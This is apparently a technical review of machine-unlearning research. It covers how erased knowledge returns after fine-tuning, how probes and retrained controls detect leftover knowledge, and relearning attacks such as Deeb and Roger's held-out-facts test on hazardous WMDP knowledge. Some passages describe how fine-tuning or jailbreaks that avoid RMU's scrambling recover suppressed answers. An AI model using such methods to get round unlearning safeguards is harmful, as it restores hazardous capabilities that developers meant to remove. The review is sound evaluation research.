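$$(x_1 \wedge x_2 \wedge x_3 \wedge x_4) \vee (x_5 \wedge x_6 \wedge x_7 \wedge x_8) \vee \dots$$

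where ∧ means "and" and ∨ means "or". Each bracket is a clause, and the formula is true if at least one clause is. Kodama and colleagues treat each clause as one piece of knowledge.

They could inspect the weights directly because of earlier work by Adler, Alistarh and Shavit (2025), in *Towards Combinatorial Interpretability of Neural Computation*. In one of that paper's examples, a network with 16 hidden neurons learned eight clauses of two variables each. Variables 3 and 11 formed a clause, and both had positive weights on the same six neurons. Each of those neurons computes roughly

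$$\text{ReLU}(x_3 + x_{11} - b)$$

for some threshold *b*, so it responds when both variables are true. The neurons also serve other clauses. Variables 3 and 4 belong to different clauses but share two neurons, so setting both to true produces a weaker false signal. Neurons with negative output weights cancel it.

Adler and colleagues could reconstruct the formula from the first layer alone. They took the absolute value of every weight and paired each variable with the variable whose weights correlated most closely with its own. When the network had enough training data to learn the formula well, this method found nearly every pair.

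### Recovery after three methods of unlearning

Kodama and colleagues used formulas with four to eight clauses of four to eight variables each, and erased one or two clauses. They compared gradient ascent and negative task vectors with distillation, which trains a new network from random weights to imitate the old one. For distillation, they used only data without the target clause. They tuned each method on one formula so that the network missed every example of the target clause but still recognised the other clauses as well as possible.

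They then fine-tuned the unlearned networks for up to 60 epochs, or passes through the data, and recorded when each network again recognised 80% of examples that satisfied the target clause. The table covers formulas in which no two clauses shared a variable, and gives the median number of epochs among runs that reached 80%. The last column gives the cosine distance between the weights before and after unlearning, where 0 means the same direction and 1 means perpendicular.

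| Method | Fine-tuning on target clause | Fine-tuning on all clauses | Fine-tuning on other clauses only | Cosine distance from original weights |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient ascent | 7 | 9 | 37 (54% of runs never recovered) | 0.000 to 0.002 |
| Task vector | 10 | 10 | 14 (17% never recovered) | 0.004 to 0.017 |
| Distillation | 17 | never | never | 0.989 to 1.013 |

Training on only the other clauses is the most revealing test, because it includes no examples of the target clause. The target clause still recovered in 46% of runs after gradient ascent and 83% after task vectors. When clauses shared variables, these figures rose to 83% and 100%, with median recovery times of 25 and 6 epochs. Distillation had prevented all recovery when clauses shared no variables, but 6% of runs recovered when they did, at epoch 59.

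The 80% threshold counts only correct detections, so a network that had become more likely to answer "true" on any input would also pass. The absolute value had a similar effect on the autoencoders, raising their output on every kind of input. Training only on examples that satisfy the target clause could make a network answer "true" more often. This may explain why the distilled networks passed after 17 epochs of such training but never passed when the data covered all the clauses. It is less likely to explain the revivals after training on other clauses, because that training never revived a distilled network unless clauses shared variables.

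Kodama and colleagues suggest that a distilled network arranges its weights around the clauses it was taught, leaving no easy place to add another. If so, recovery time partly measures how easily a network can learn something new. In *Removing Information Content Does Not Certify Tamper Resistance in Open-Weight Models*, Rosati, Carbo and colleagues (2026) prove that recovery time can change while the information in a model stays the same. They also construct a model that has no information about the answers but recovers in a single training step.

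The distances show how little gradient ascent and task vectors changed the weights. They are weaker evidence about distillation, because a new network can learn the same functions in different neurons. A network trained from a different random start might have weights nearly perpendicular to the original's even if it had learned every clause.

### The path back

Kodama and colleagues considered two explanations for the revivals. The edits were so small that random changes during fine-tuning might have undone them. Alternatively, training on the other clauses might have pulled shared parts of the network back to their old state. To decide between these, they took each neuron's weights for the variables of one clause and calculated how much of the change made by fine-tuning lay along the line of the change that would restore the original weights.

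After training only on other clauses, networks unlearned with task vectors had an average fraction of 0.99 to 1.00 for the target clause, and those unlearned with gradient ascent had 0.98 to 0.99. A change in a random direction would average about 0.42 for a clause of four variables and 0.29 for a clause of eight, so random drift does not explain these values.

However, part of the alignment may come from symmetry. Where clauses share no variables, the variables within a clause are interchangeable in the data, so almost any training tends to change their weights by similar amounts. Erasure and later fine-tuning could then move the weights along the same line even if fine-tuning were not restoring anything. The weights of clauses that nobody had erased also had high fractions, from 0.96 to 0.99 in the task-vector networks. The measure is also the same whichever way the weights move along the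 line. The clause's return is better evidence that the edited weights still contained most of what the network needed to recognise it.

### Larger networks

Neither study tests unlearning in a large pretrained model. Samanta and colleagues say their results do not establish that language models follow the same dynamics. Their theorem also requires the target to be independent of everything the network keeps, and facts in text rarely are. Kodama and colleagues leave to future work whether their results apply to models used in practice.

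Some of the same effects appear in larger networks, although researchers cannot trace them as exactly. Yang, Kim and colleagues (2025), in *Erase or Hide?*, estimated how much individual neurons in a 3-billion-parameter language model raised or lowered the probability of the answers it was meant to forget. Common unlearning methods mostly strengthened the neurons that lowered that probability and did less to weaken those that raised it. This resembles what happened in the autoencoders, where the target still raised its own score but a lower bias hid it. *An Illusion of Unlearning?* likewise attributes much of the apparent success of many methods to a mismatch between a network's last-layer features and its classifier.

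Unrelated training can also revive forgotten material in larger networks. *The Illusion of Unlearning* reported that concepts erased from image generators returned after fine-tuning on general or unrelated prompts. Kodama and colleagues set out to test this effect in networks they could inspect. Siddiqui, Weller and colleagues (2025), in *From Dormant to Deleted*, found the effect in image classifiers that had unlearned unusual pictures of aeroplanes. For several unlearning methods, fine-tuning on the retain set alone raised accuracy on the forgotten pictures from about 50% to nearly 100%. A control network retrained without those pictures stayed at 50% under the same fine-tuning, so the gain came from information the unlearned networks still held.

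In those classifiers, unlearned networks further from the original weights resisted recovery better, as the distilled networks did. The relationship is weaker in language models. In *Distance Is Not Enough*, Chen, Hsieh and colleagues (2026) measured the rank correlation between distance and the amount of forgotten text that fine-tuning brought back. It was −0.56 in a model with 1 billion parameters and −0.17 in one with 3 billion, where −1 would mean that greater distance always went with less recovery. A score that favours changes to weights that matter more for the forgotten text than for the retained text had stronger correlations with recovery, −0.92 and −0.72.

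Chen and colleagues attribute this to gradients, which can change a weight in a linear layer only if the fine-tuning data activate that weight's input. If only the forgotten text activates the inputs to the edited weights, the edit survives fine-tuning on retained text. For the same reason, the autoencoder's target column stayed at exactly 0.2 when the target was absent from the inputs. Training on retained data can therefore preserve both a good edit and the knowledge that a poor edit missed.

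## What do probes of a model's internal activity show after unlearning?

In networks too large to trace, researchers look for leftover knowledge by training probes on the activations. They run the model on inputs with known labels and record the activations at one layer. They then train the probe, a small classifier, to predict the labels from some of these records and test it on the rest, keeping the model's own weights frozen.

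The results bear on three claims that are easy to confuse. The first is that the activations *h* contain information about the answer *Y*, so *I*(*h*; *Y*) > 0. The second is that a given decoder can read that information, which the usable information *I*_V(*h* → *Y*) measures. The third is that the model uses the information, meaning its answers would change if someone altered that part of the activations.

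A probe that beats guessing on new inputs shows that the information is present in the layer it reads, though the model's later layers may not use it. If the probe does no better than guessing, the information may still be there, because the test covered only one kind of decoder, one layer and one set of prompts.

### Did the probe learn the task itself?

A probe trains on labelled examples, so it may learn the task from them. Hewitt and Liang (2019), in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, point out that if the activations preserve the whole input, a flexible enough probe with enough examples can learn any task. They therefore compare the real task with a control task that has random labels. In one experiment, the probe predicted a word's part of speech from the activations of ELMo, an early language model. For the control task, they gave each word one of 45 tags at random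 and kept that tag wherever the word appeared. A probe can do well on the control task only by memorising each word's tag. The probe's selectivity is its accuracy on the real task minus its accuracy on the control task.

A linear probe scored 97.2% on the real tags and 71.2% on the random ones, a selectivity of 26.0 points. A probe with a hidden layer of 1,000 units scored 97.3% and 92.8%, a selectivity of only 4.5 points. Cutting the hidden layer to ten units lowered the score on random tags to 80.6% and the score on real tags by only 0.1 points. The property may still be present when selectivity is low. The review *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026) notes that low selectivity leaves open whether the probe relied on the property or on something else.

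Control scores also depend on the activations being probed. ELMo's first layer gave slightly higher accuracy on the real tags than its second but lower selectivity, possibly because a word's identity is easier to read from the first layer. *Probing via Prompting* (2022) reports a related problem. Its probe scored 74.5% on random tags, which would make it the least selective probe in the paper, but another test had suggested the opposite. The paper therefore questions whether making labels random guarantees that only the probe can have learned them.

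Individual facts are much like a control task, because a person's name doesn't determine where they were born. A probe trained on people and their birth cities can memorise the pairs just as it memorises random tags. Researchers therefore have to test the probe on people whose birth cities were not in its training data.

*Two Timescales of Forgetting in Fine-tuning of Language Models* (2026) follows this principle with text generated by an artificial grammar. Some of the grammar's rules are deleted from the fine-tuning data, and the rest are kept. A probe learns to identify the hidden symbol behind a stretch of text, using only text that follows the kept rules. It is then tested on text in which one kept rule is replaced with a deleted rule for the same symbol. The probe can succeed only if the model still represents the deleted rules in the same way as the kept ones.

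Testing a probe on facts it wasn't trained on rules out the possibility that the probe memorised the answers, but the model may still have inferred them from knowledge that unlearning wasn't meant to remove. Checking for this requires a control model retrained without the unlearned data.

### Forgotten image classes

*An Illusion of Unlearning?* shows how much a control can change the conclusion. The researchers made image classifiers unlearn whole classes of pictures, then froze each network and trained a new linear classifier, the probe, on its last-layer features. They trained the probe with labelled pictures from every class, including the forgotten ones. The probe learns the forgotten classes from these labels, so it tests whether the network's features still separate them.

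The table gives the probes' accuracy on forgotten classes, in per cent. Random labelling fine-tunes the network on forgotten pictures with wrong labels, and SalUn does the same but changes only the weights that matter most for those pictures. NegGrad+ is a form of gradient difference. SCRUB trains a copy of the network to match the original's outputs on retained pictures and differ from them on forgotten ones. UNSIR damages the network with specially made noise, then repairs it by training on retained pictures.

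| Model | CIFAR-10, 1 of 10 classes | CIFAR-100, 1 of 100 | CIFAR-100, 10 of 100 | Tiny-ImageNet, 20 of 200 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 94.0 | 75.0 | 75.9 | 66.1 |
| Retrained control | 77.4 | 85.2 | 60.9 | 30.4 |
| Random labelling | 92.5 | 79.0 | 72.1 | 57.8 |
| SalUn | 92.6 | 77.8 | 72.7 | 56.5 |
| NegGrad+ | 67.1 | 67.2 | 62.3 | 54.7 |
| SCRUB | 74.8 | 72.4 | 66.9 | 56.9 |
| UNSIR | 85.3 | 73.6 | 67.6 | 61.1 |

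The unlearned networks' own outputs identified the forgotten classes less than 1% of the time in most of these cases, and never more than 15%. The probes did far better, but so did the probe on the control, which had never seen the forgotten pictures, because features learned from other classes were enough to separate a new one.

When a single CIFAR-100 class was unlearned, the control scored higher than every unlearned network and even the original, so the probe gives no evidence of leftover knowledge. After 20 Tiny-ImageNet classes were unlearned, every unlearned network scored at least 24 points above the control, which is good evidence that unlearning was incomplete. A linear probe could read the information in all these networks, so only the excess over the control is evidence about unlearning.

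*Erased, but Not Gone* (Yong, Ong and Chan, 2026) reports a similar test on CIFAR-10 with the same architecture. Its control scored 45.1%, far below the 77.4% above. The baseline evidently depends on how researchers train the network and the probe, so each study needs its own baseline. SCRUB scored 46.0%, within a point of this control. Amnesiac and POUR-P scored 74.7% and 83.4%, although the models they produced never predicted the forgotten class. UNSIR scored 54.2%, but the probe's accuracy on the retained classes had fallen from 98.1% to 23.9%, so general damage explains much of that low score.

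These classifiers can also hold information that their outputs don't use. *An Illusion of Unlearning?* applied NegGrad+ to only the final layer, which left the features identical to the original model's. Accuracy on the forgotten CIFAR-10 class fell to zero, while accuracy on the other classes stayed at 93.1%, slightly higher than when NegGrad+ changed the whole network.

They explain this with neural collapse, a pattern in which long training gathers the features of each class *k* tightly around their average μ_k and aligns the final layer's weight vector *w_k* with it. If the averages stay fixed, gradient ascent on class *k* leads to

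$$w_k = -(1-\gamma)\,\mu_k, \qquad 0 < \gamma < 1$$

The weight vector for class *k* now points directly away from pictures of that class, with a cosine of −1. Every other class has a higher cosine with those pictures, so a classifier that picks the class with the highest cosine never chooses *k* for them.

### Comparing activations with a retrained control

Some studies measure how closely the unlearned network's activations resemble the control's, instead of using a probe. Yong and colleagues used centred kernel alignment (CKA), which compares how two networks arrange the same inputs relative to one another and equals 1 when the arrangements are identical. They took the normal range on the forgotten pictures, 0.777 to 0.836, from ten networks retrained with different random seeds. SCRUB scored 0.517, although it had matched the control under the linear probe.

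Such a difference may have nothing to do with knowledge of the forgotten class. Applying an invertible map to the activations generally changes CKA, even though a refitted readout can undo the map. Yong and colleagues use the comparison as a diagnostic and warn that a score in the normal range does not prove complete forgetting either.

Cosma and Finke (2026), in *RULER*, made a finer comparison for individual records. They trained small networks on ten datasets of tabular records, such as credit applications, and unlearned 1%, 5% or 10% of the records with four methods. Each control started from the same random seed as the original network. Let *s*(*x*) be the cosine similarity between the unlearned network's and the control's last hidden activations for record *x*. Their main score is

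$$M_2 = \operatorname{mean}_{\text{forget}} s(x) - \operatorname{median}_{\text{retain}} s(x)$$

A negative *M*₂ means that the two networks agree less about the forgotten records than about the retained ones. On average, all four methods passed the output tests, including a test of whether a network's outputs reveal if a record was in its training data. But *M*₂ was negative in all 12 combinations of method and forget-set size, and significantly so in 10. The gaps were tiny, between 0.0008 and 0.0047.

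The score compares a mean with a median, which may account for much of the result. Some retained records have unusually low similarities, which pull the group's mean below its median, so a forget set with the same distribution of similarities would also get a negative score. All 12 gaps were significant with the median, but when Cosma and Finke used the mean for both groups, five changed sign and only three were significant on the same statistical test. They found that *M*₂ averaged about zero between pairs of retrained controls, but those pairs came from different random seeds, unlike the networks in the main comparison.

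The main experiments used the whole dataset at every training step. With small random batches, which are more common, *M*₂ became positive for three of the four methods. On average, unlearning had also moved the forgotten records further from the control, so it created part of the gap rather than failing to remove it. The study supports the claim that unlearned networks can differ slightly from retrained ones. No decoder in the study recovered the contents of a record, and Cosma and Finke say they did not demonstrate an exploitable risk for a classifier that users can reach only through its outputs.

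Cosma and Finke also propose a score meant to work without a control. It ranks how close each forgotten record lies to its nearest retained neighbour, and its expected value after successful unlearning is 0.5. In a network trained to classify the gender of faces, photographs of the people to be forgotten scored between 0.73 and 0.94 before unlearning. Gradient ascent and fine-tuning on the retained photographs left scores of 0.70 to 0.91, which Cosma and Finke read as a sign that the network still stored identities. On the tabular data, however, retrained controls departed from 0.5 about as much as unlearned networks did, so the score is hard to interpret without a control.

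### Putting a feature back

To find out whether a model can use a feature, researchers have to change the model's activations. Jang, Lee and colleagues (2026) did this in *Suppression or Deletion* with image classifiers pretrained on a large image collection and fine-tuned on ten classes. They tested 12 methods, including retraining, on two forgotten classes: birds in CIFAR-10 and petrol pumps in ImageNette. They used a sparse autoencoder to find 20 or 40 latents that were active mainly for the forgotten class. Switching off those latents lowered accuracy on that class by 83 to 99 percentage points and barely affected the other classes, so the classifier relied on those latents.

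For each picture of the forgotten class, they then ran both the original and the unlearned network and changed each chosen latent from its unlearned value *z*_u to

$$z = z_u + \alpha\,(z_o - z_u)$$

where *z*_o is its value in the original network. Setting α = 1 would copy the original value. They used α = 10, so a latent that was 1 in the original and 0 after unlearning became 10.

In the network unlearned with random labelling, accuracy on birds rose from 0% to 100% at each of the three layers tested. It rose from 6% to 100% in the SCRUB network, and from 0% to between 95.7% and 99.6% in the retrained control. Jang and colleagues attribute the control's rise to general visual features learned in pretraining, which they did not repeat for the control. But the control's fine-tuning included no pictures labelled "bird". If the inserted values can make even this network answer "bird", they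 may supply most of the answer.

The inserted values also come from the original network's response to the same picture, which someone with only the unlearned weights would not have. The experiment therefore shows that later layers can respond to the feature when someone supplies it, but not that the unlearned network still computes it.

One method, EU-K, stayed at 0% on both datasets, which Jang and colleagues count as effective deletion. But EU-K works by resetting layers, and if those layers come after the point of insertion, the score shows only that those layers no longer respond to the feature. Earlier layers may still compute it.

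*Multilingual Unlearning in LLMs* (2026) offers better evidence that a model can still use what it retains, because the intervention contains none of the forgotten facts. The researchers made a separate forget set by shuffling authors from the retain set, then unlearned it from another copy of the language model. From this they estimated steering vectors, which are fixed vectors added to each layer's activations, to capture the general effect of unlearning. Adding these vectors to the middle and later layers of the model under test recovered more than half of its lost performance on the English forget set, and part of it in other languages. The model therefore still held information that its later layers could turn into correct answers. The researchers chose the steering strength that recovered the most, so the result is a worst case for the developer.

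### A theorem about hidden-state leakage

Reisizadeh, Ruan and colleagues (2026), in *Do LLMs Really Forget?*, try to prove that a language model can hide knowledge from its output while keeping it in its activations. Let *C* be the prompt and the answer so far, *R* the activations in the last layer, *Z* the next token the model produces, and *S* the meaning of the correct answer. For any direction *v* of length 1, they write

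$$R = r_0 + (\mu_S + \zeta)\,v + \xi$$

where *r*₀ is the average activation, μ_S is the average position along *v* for answers with meaning *S*, ζ is the remaining variation along *v*, and ξ is everything perpendicular to *v*. The output layer gives every token a score. If moving along *v* raises all the scores equally, the probabilities of the tokens don't change. Let ε measure how far the output layer departs from this, and let τ² be the variance of ζ. The theorem then gives two bounds:

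$$I(S;R) \ge \frac12 \log\left(1 + \frac{N(\mu_S)}{\tau^2}\right), \qquad I(S;Z \mid C) \le \varepsilon^2\,\mathrm{Var}(\mu_S)$$

Here *N* is the entropy power, a measure of how spread out a continuous quantity is. When ε = 0, the output gives no further information about *S*, but the activations can contain an arbitrarily large amount of information about it.

The underlying idea is sound, since information can lie along a direction that the output layer doesn't use, as it did in the classifiers with an edited final layer. But the theorem's assumptions conflict with its description of the model. The proof requires ζ and ξ to be independent of *C* and *S*, and ζ to be Gaussian. Reisizadeh and colleagues also define *R* as a fixed function of *C*, which makes ζ a function of *C* and *S*. A function of *C* and *S* can be independent of them only if it is constant, so ζ cannot be both independent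 of them and Gaussian noise.

The two bounds also measure different things, because only the bound on the output is conditioned on the prompt. A language model chooses its next token from the prompt alone, without seeing the correct answer, so *I*(*S*; *Z* | *C*) is zero for every such model, even one that has unlearned nothing and answers perfectly. The bound on the activations includes information about the answer that comes from the prompt. If each question has one correct answer and the activations show which question was asked, *I*(*S*; *R*) takes its largest possible value, as it would even in a retrained control or a network with random weights. The lower bound therefore doesn't account for what a retrained model would also encode. A fair comparison would hold the question fixed and vary the fact, as in Deeb and Roger's two worlds with different founding dates.

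The lower bound is also uninformative for many facts. If *S* has only finitely many possible values, such as years or cities, then so does μ_S. The entropy power of μ_S is then zero, which makes the lower bound zero bits.

The experiments in the same paper are stronger evidence. Reisizadeh and colleagues trained a probe, in the form of a new output layer, on the activations of each hidden layer. They used 80% of the forget set for training and had each probe write answers to the other 20%. On one question about a news story, a model unlearned with NPO answered 2004, but the probe on layer 28 gave the correct answer, 2005. On TOFU, almost all the unlearning methods leaked more through the probes than through the model's own output.

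These results show that a trained decoder can correctly answer questions outside its training set, but not how many of those answers come from knowledge that unlearning failed to remove. The study reports no retrained control, and on TOFU such a control already answers many of the forgotten questions. The TOFU forget set also has 400 questions about only 20 authors, so if the split separated questions but not authors, the probe was trained on other facts about the people it was tested on. The probe is also large, since a new output layer for LLaMA2-7B has about 131 million weights.

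### When a probe finds nothing

A probe that fails may be too weak. Linear probes found little hazardous knowledge in models unlearned with RMU. The generative probe of Reisizadeh and colleagues extracted substantially more of it from an RMU model than from models unlearned with NPO or its variant SimNPO, although RMU had done better than both on the multiple-choice test. Without a control, some of that knowledge may have come from the probe's own training. But a four-option decoder and a free-text decoder clearly can produce different rankings of the same methods, just as linear and joint decoders differ in what they recover from overlapping features.

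A probe may also fail because the model now represents the information differently. *Lost or Hidden?* (2026) studied image classifiers that learned one task and then another. Probes for the old task became less accurate after the new training, but a linear translation between the old and new activations restored most of their accuracy, so much of the information was still present in different coordinates. A probe fitted only on kept rules could fail for the same reason if fine-tuning had changed how the model represents the deleted ones.

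Finally, the knowledge may be in the weights without appearing in the activations that the probe receives. Deeb and Roger point out that probes on RMU models fail to reach high accuracy, even though jailbreaks (prompts written to get around a safeguard) can still extract the answers. One likely reason is that RMU scrambles activations only on text that the model treats as part of the forget set. A jailbreak that avoids triggering the scrambling lets the later layers compute the answer as before, but a probe trained on ordinary questions receives only scrambled activations. Probing the model on the jailbreak prompts might reveal the knowledge, but an auditor would first have to find those prompts, and the failure of some prompts is only weak evidence that others would fail too.

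## How can recovering knowledge be told apart from teaching it again?

Suppose an attacker fine-tunes an unlearned model on the founding year of the World Health Organization, and the model then answers 1948. A model that had never learned the fact would give the same answer after the same training. An attack that trains and tests on the same facts therefore cannot show, on its own, whether the knowledge survived unlearning or came from the attack.

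To tell recovery from reteaching, researchers can measure how quickly the knowledge returns, run the same attack on a control model retrained without the forgotten data, or fine-tune on some of the forgotten facts and test on others.

Speed is the easiest difference to measure. Uncovering hidden knowledge should take fewer training steps, or fewer examples, than learning it afresh. But Deeb and Roger object that this measure lacks a reliable baseline. If accuracy returns after 50 steps, nobody can tell whether that is fast without knowing how many steps a model that never had the knowledge would need. Developers can also slow down fine-tuning without removing any knowledge. And a model that Rosati and colleagues constructed recovered in one step, although it contained no information about the answers.

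### Comparing with a retrained control

A control network, retrained without the data to be forgotten, provides the missing baseline. Siddiqui and colleagues worked with image classifiers because they had enough compute to retrain them and because the right outcome is clear. If a classifier should forget 500 particular photographs, the ideal result is a network trained on all the others. A developer who wants a language model to forget how to make bioweapons, by contrast, has to decide which biology is forbidden and which texts taught it.

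They trained ResNet-18, a network with about 11 million weights, on the 50,000 small pictures of CIFAR-10, then unlearned 500 pictures of aeroplanes. They chose the most unusual aeroplanes, of which the control recognised just under half. Typical pictures would have made the test useless, because the control recognises a typical aeroplane whether or not it has seen that picture. A random sample would have had the same problem, since most pictures are typical.

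The attack fine-tuned each network for ten epochs on the retained pictures plus 0, 10 or 100 of the forgotten ones, then tested it on other forgotten pictures. Fine-tuning on retained pictures alone raised accuracy from about 50% to nearly 100% in some networks, including those unlearned with SCRUB, random labelling and circuit breakers, a method that pushes activations on forgotten material away from their original directions. The control's accuracy stayed near 50%.

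The control also measures how much the attack teaches. Adding some forgotten aeroplane pictures to the fine-tuning data slightly raised the control's accuracy on the others. When the 500 unusual pictures came from all ten classes, adding up to 100 of them did not raise its accuracy on the rest.

Weight distortion adds random noise to every weight and then trains on the retained pictures. Distance regularisation trains on the retained pictures while rewarding distance from the original weights. On Imagenette, a set of larger pictures, each network recognised the following percentages of unusual forgotten pictures.

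| Method | After unlearning | After fine-tuning on retained pictures | With ten forgotten pictures added |
|---|---|---|---|
| Retrained control | 67.5 | 63.5 | 64.2 |
| SCRUB | 85.7 | 93.4 | 94.2 |
| Weight distortion | 74.0 | 78.9 | 81.1 |
| Distance regularisation | 84.4 | 73.9 | 75.8 |

Fine-tuning lowered the score for distance regularisation, but every unlearned network still ended at least ten points above the control.

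A common privacy test did not detect the problem. It uses a network's loss on a picture to predict whether the picture was in the training data. On CIFAR-10 it was right 51.6% of the time for SCRUB and 52.2% for the control, compared with 50% for random guessing.

### How other training revives forgotten material

Harvey and Stone (1995), in *Unicycling Helps Your French*, gave a geometric reason why training on one task can revive another. Let *A* be the weights after a network has learned a task, *B* the weights after it has partly forgotten the task, and *C* weights that solve an unrelated task. Training that moves straight from *B* towards *C* at first also approaches *A* if

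$$(C-B)\cdot(A-B) = \lVert B-A\rVert^2 - (C-A)\cdot(B-A)$$

is positive. In a space with many dimensions, a random disturbance *B* − *A* is almost perpendicular to *C* − *A*, so the last term is usually small and the condition holds.

The experiments showed a weaker effect than the geometry predicts. A network learned 100 random associations, forgot some of them while learning five new ones, and then trained on another five. After one epoch of this last training, performance on the original 100 had improved in 63.4% of 380 runs, but the share of runs with improvement fell below half after the fifth epoch. When random noise caused the forgetting, the share was 65.3% after one epoch and stayed above half for all 50 epochs.

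The retained pictures helped shape the image classifiers' original weights, so training on them probably pulls the network back toward those weights more strongly than training on an unrelated task would. Consistent with this, Siddiqui and colleagues found weaker recovery when they replaced the retained pictures with test pictures the network had never seen.

They found that models farther from their original weights tended to resist recovery better. They also measured accuracy along the straight line between the original and unlearned weights. Accuracy stayed high along the whole line for SCRUB but collapsed partway for the retrained control. One method produced such a collapse without moving the weights far, and it resisted recovery less well, so distance predicted resistance better than the collapse did.

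The most resistant methods, which moved the weights further, had the lowest accuracy on ordinary test pictures. Even their resistance was incomplete. On CIFAR-10, one epoch of weight distortion brought accuracy on the forgotten aeroplanes down to 43.5%, and fine-tuning on retained pictures raised it to 61.1%. General repair may explain part of this rise, because accuracy on the test pictures also rose, from 84.5% to 90.1%. Distance regularisation lost its resistance on a larger network, ResNet-34, when Siddiqui and colleagues reused the settings from the smaller one.

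### Why relearning some facts restores others

Retraining a large language model for every test takes too much compute. The held-out facts test avoids this by comparing facts instead of models. The attacker trains the unlearned model on some of the forgotten facts and tries to recover others that cannot be inferred from them.

The effect behind the test was known long before language models. Hinton and Plaut (1987), in *Using Fast Weights to Deblur Old Memories*, taught a small network 100 random pairs of patterns, then disturbed its weights by teaching it five new pairs. When they retrained it on 50 of the old pairs, its performance on the other 50 at first improved almost as fast. The same happened when they retrained it on only ten. Because the pairs were random, the ten contained no information about the other 90. But the network had stored all the pairs across the same weights, so retraining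 on some pairs moved those weights back towards values that worked for all of them.

Stone and Jupp (2007), in *Free-Lunch Learning*, proved that this happens in a linear network with weights *w*, input *x* and output *w* · *x*. Suppose the network has *n* weights and forgetting adds a random vector *v* to them. Relearning *r* associations removes the part of *v* in the span of their inputs. On average, this part accounts for *r*/*n* of *v*'s squared length. If the inputs are random, the expected squared error on the other associations falls by the same fraction. For example, relearning 50 associations in a network with 100 weights halves the expected squared error on the rest.

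This formula predicts almost no recovery for large models. In a model with 8 billion weights, relearning 628 facts would undo less than a ten-millionth of random damage. Substantial recovery would therefore suggest that unlearning had changed something the facts have in common.

A variant of the linear network shows how much that matters. Let every input have a cosine of 0.3 with a shared direction *u* and be random otherwise, and let unlearning move the weights along *u*. Relearning *r* facts then removes a fraction

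$$\frac{0.09}{0.09 + 0.91/r}$$

of the error on the others, however many weights the network has, provided there are far more weights than facts. That is half the error for 10 facts and 98% for 628. The facts can be unrelated in content, because relearning only has to undo the shared change. Conversely, Hinton and Plaut point out that the effect disappears if the inputs are at right angles to one another. The test therefore needs facts that reveal nothing about one another but that unlearning has suppressed in a shared way.

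### The test of Deeb and Roger

Deeb and Roger randomly split the forgotten facts into a training part *T* and a validation part *V*. The developer unlearns both, and the attacker receives the unlearned weights and the facts in *T*. The best unlearning method is then the one that leaves the strongest attack with the lowest accuracy on *V*:

$$U^* = \arg\min_U \max_{\text{Attack}} \mathbb{E}_{(V,T)}\left[\text{Accuracy}_V\left(\text{Attack}_T\left(U_{T\cup V}(\theta)\right)\right)\right]$$

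Nobody can try every attack, so they used one, which they call retraining on *T* (RTT). They fine-tuned the unlearned model on *T* and then asked it questions about *V*.

Their main model was Llama 3 8B, an open language model from Meta. Three of the four datasets cover knowledge from pretraining, the initial training on a large body of text: the years of major twentieth-century events, questions from the general-knowledge benchmark MMLU, and hazardous knowledge from WMDP. The fourth contains random birth years for invented people, which they first taught the model by fine-tuning. They divided each dataset into five splits of 157 questions, trained on four (628 questions) and tested on the fifth. They did this for two choices of test split, with six learning rates and six epochs of training, and reported the best accuracy.

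They compared gradient difference, RMU and random incorrect answers (RIA), which fine-tunes the model on a false statement for each wrong option. They chose the strength of unlearning so that accuracy on retained questions fell by at most 5%. Unlearning used plain sentences, while the attack and the test used four-option multiple-choice questions.

Their measure is the recovery rate:

$$\text{Recovery rate} = \frac{\text{accuracy on } V \text{ of the unlearned model after RTT}}{\text{accuracy on } V \text{ of the original model after RTT}}$$

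The original model gets the same fine-tuning because practice with multiple-choice questions can improve the score of a model that has forgotten nothing.

The recovery rate was at least 88% for all three unlearning methods on all three datasets of pretrained knowledge. The attack still recovered most of the forgotten years even when Deeb and Roger applied RMU so strongly that accuracy on retained questions fell to 25%. It also restored most of the lost accuracy in the RMU version of Zephyr-7B that Li and colleagues had released with WMDP. The argument from the linear network implies that these methods had mostly changed something the forgotten facts shared.

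### Are the facts independent?

Higher accuracy on *V* after training on *T* suggests that the network still had the knowledge only if the same training would not raise accuracy on *V* for a model that knows neither *T* nor *V*. If it would, the attack partly teaches the answers.

The original WMDP questions don't meet this condition. Two of them are nearly identical questions about the same program in a 2014 Jeep Cherokee, and others use one template to test the same skill. Deeb and Roger used keywords to remove questions that tested the same skill and a measure of textual similarity to remove near-duplicates. This left 785 of the 3,260 questions on biology and cybersecurity. For MMLU, they sorted the subjects into ten groups with little in common and took *T* and *V* from different groups.

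Only the random birth years allowed a direct check, because a model that has never seen them is easy to obtain. After fine-tuning on *T*, such a model scored at most 31.2% on *V*, compared with 25% for guessing. Reporting the best of several learning rates and epochs can raise a guessing model's score a few points above 25%, so this result is good evidence that the birth years are independent.

There is no comparable ignorant model for the other three datasets, but such a model would probably score higher on them. For example, one MMLU question asks whether the resistance in part of an electrical meter should be low, very low, high or almost zero. Three of the options mean much the same, so someone who knows nothing about the meter can correctly pick the odd one out, "high".

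The condition also limits what the test can cover. Deeb and Roger note that a skill such as programming does not divide into independent pieces, so training on half of it may also teach the other half.

### What a recovery rate of 88% means

The recovery rate does not subtract correct guesses. Suppose that after the attack the original model scores 64% and the unlearned model 57%, with chance at 25%. The recovery rate is 57/64, or 89%. Measured from chance, the share is

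$$\frac{57-25}{64-25} \approx 82\%$$

A model that knew nothing and guessed every answer would still have a recovery rate of 25/64, or 39%.

The correction is easy to interpret if each answer is either stored in the model or picked at random from the four options. Accuracies of 64% and 57% then mean that 52% and about 43% of the answers are stored, and 43 is 82% of 52. If a model without the knowledge would score 35% rather than 25%, because some questions are easy to guess, the share falls to 76%. Most of the knowledge survives under either assumption, but a recovery rate of 88% does not mean that 88% of it survived.

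The lowest possible rate also depends on the dataset. A model that only guesses has a rate of 39% if the original model scores 64%, but 26% if the original scores 98%. With two tests of 157 questions, sampling error leaves each accuracy uncertain by up to 5.5 points, so a gap between 57% and 64% may not be real.

Some later work measures the rise in accuracy during the attack instead. *Robust LLM Unlearning Against Relearning Attacks* (2026) points out that this rise is hard to compare when methods start from different accuracies. If one model goes from 25% to 55% and another from 40% to 55%, the first rises twice as far, but both end with the same accuracy on the held-out facts. The paper therefore measures recovered knowledge by the final accuracy, and also compares methods at points where their accuracy before the attack is nearly equal. This ranks methods fairly on one dataset, but the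 final accuracy still includes answers that a model without the knowledge would get right.

### The random birth years

In the first version of Deeb and Roger's birth-year dataset, a few names mistakenly appeared more than once with different years, and the attack recovered the forgotten facts. After a reviewer asked about duplicates, Deeb and Roger replaced the repeated names with new ones and ran the experiments again. The recovery rate was then below 35% for gradient difference and RIA but remained high for RMU.

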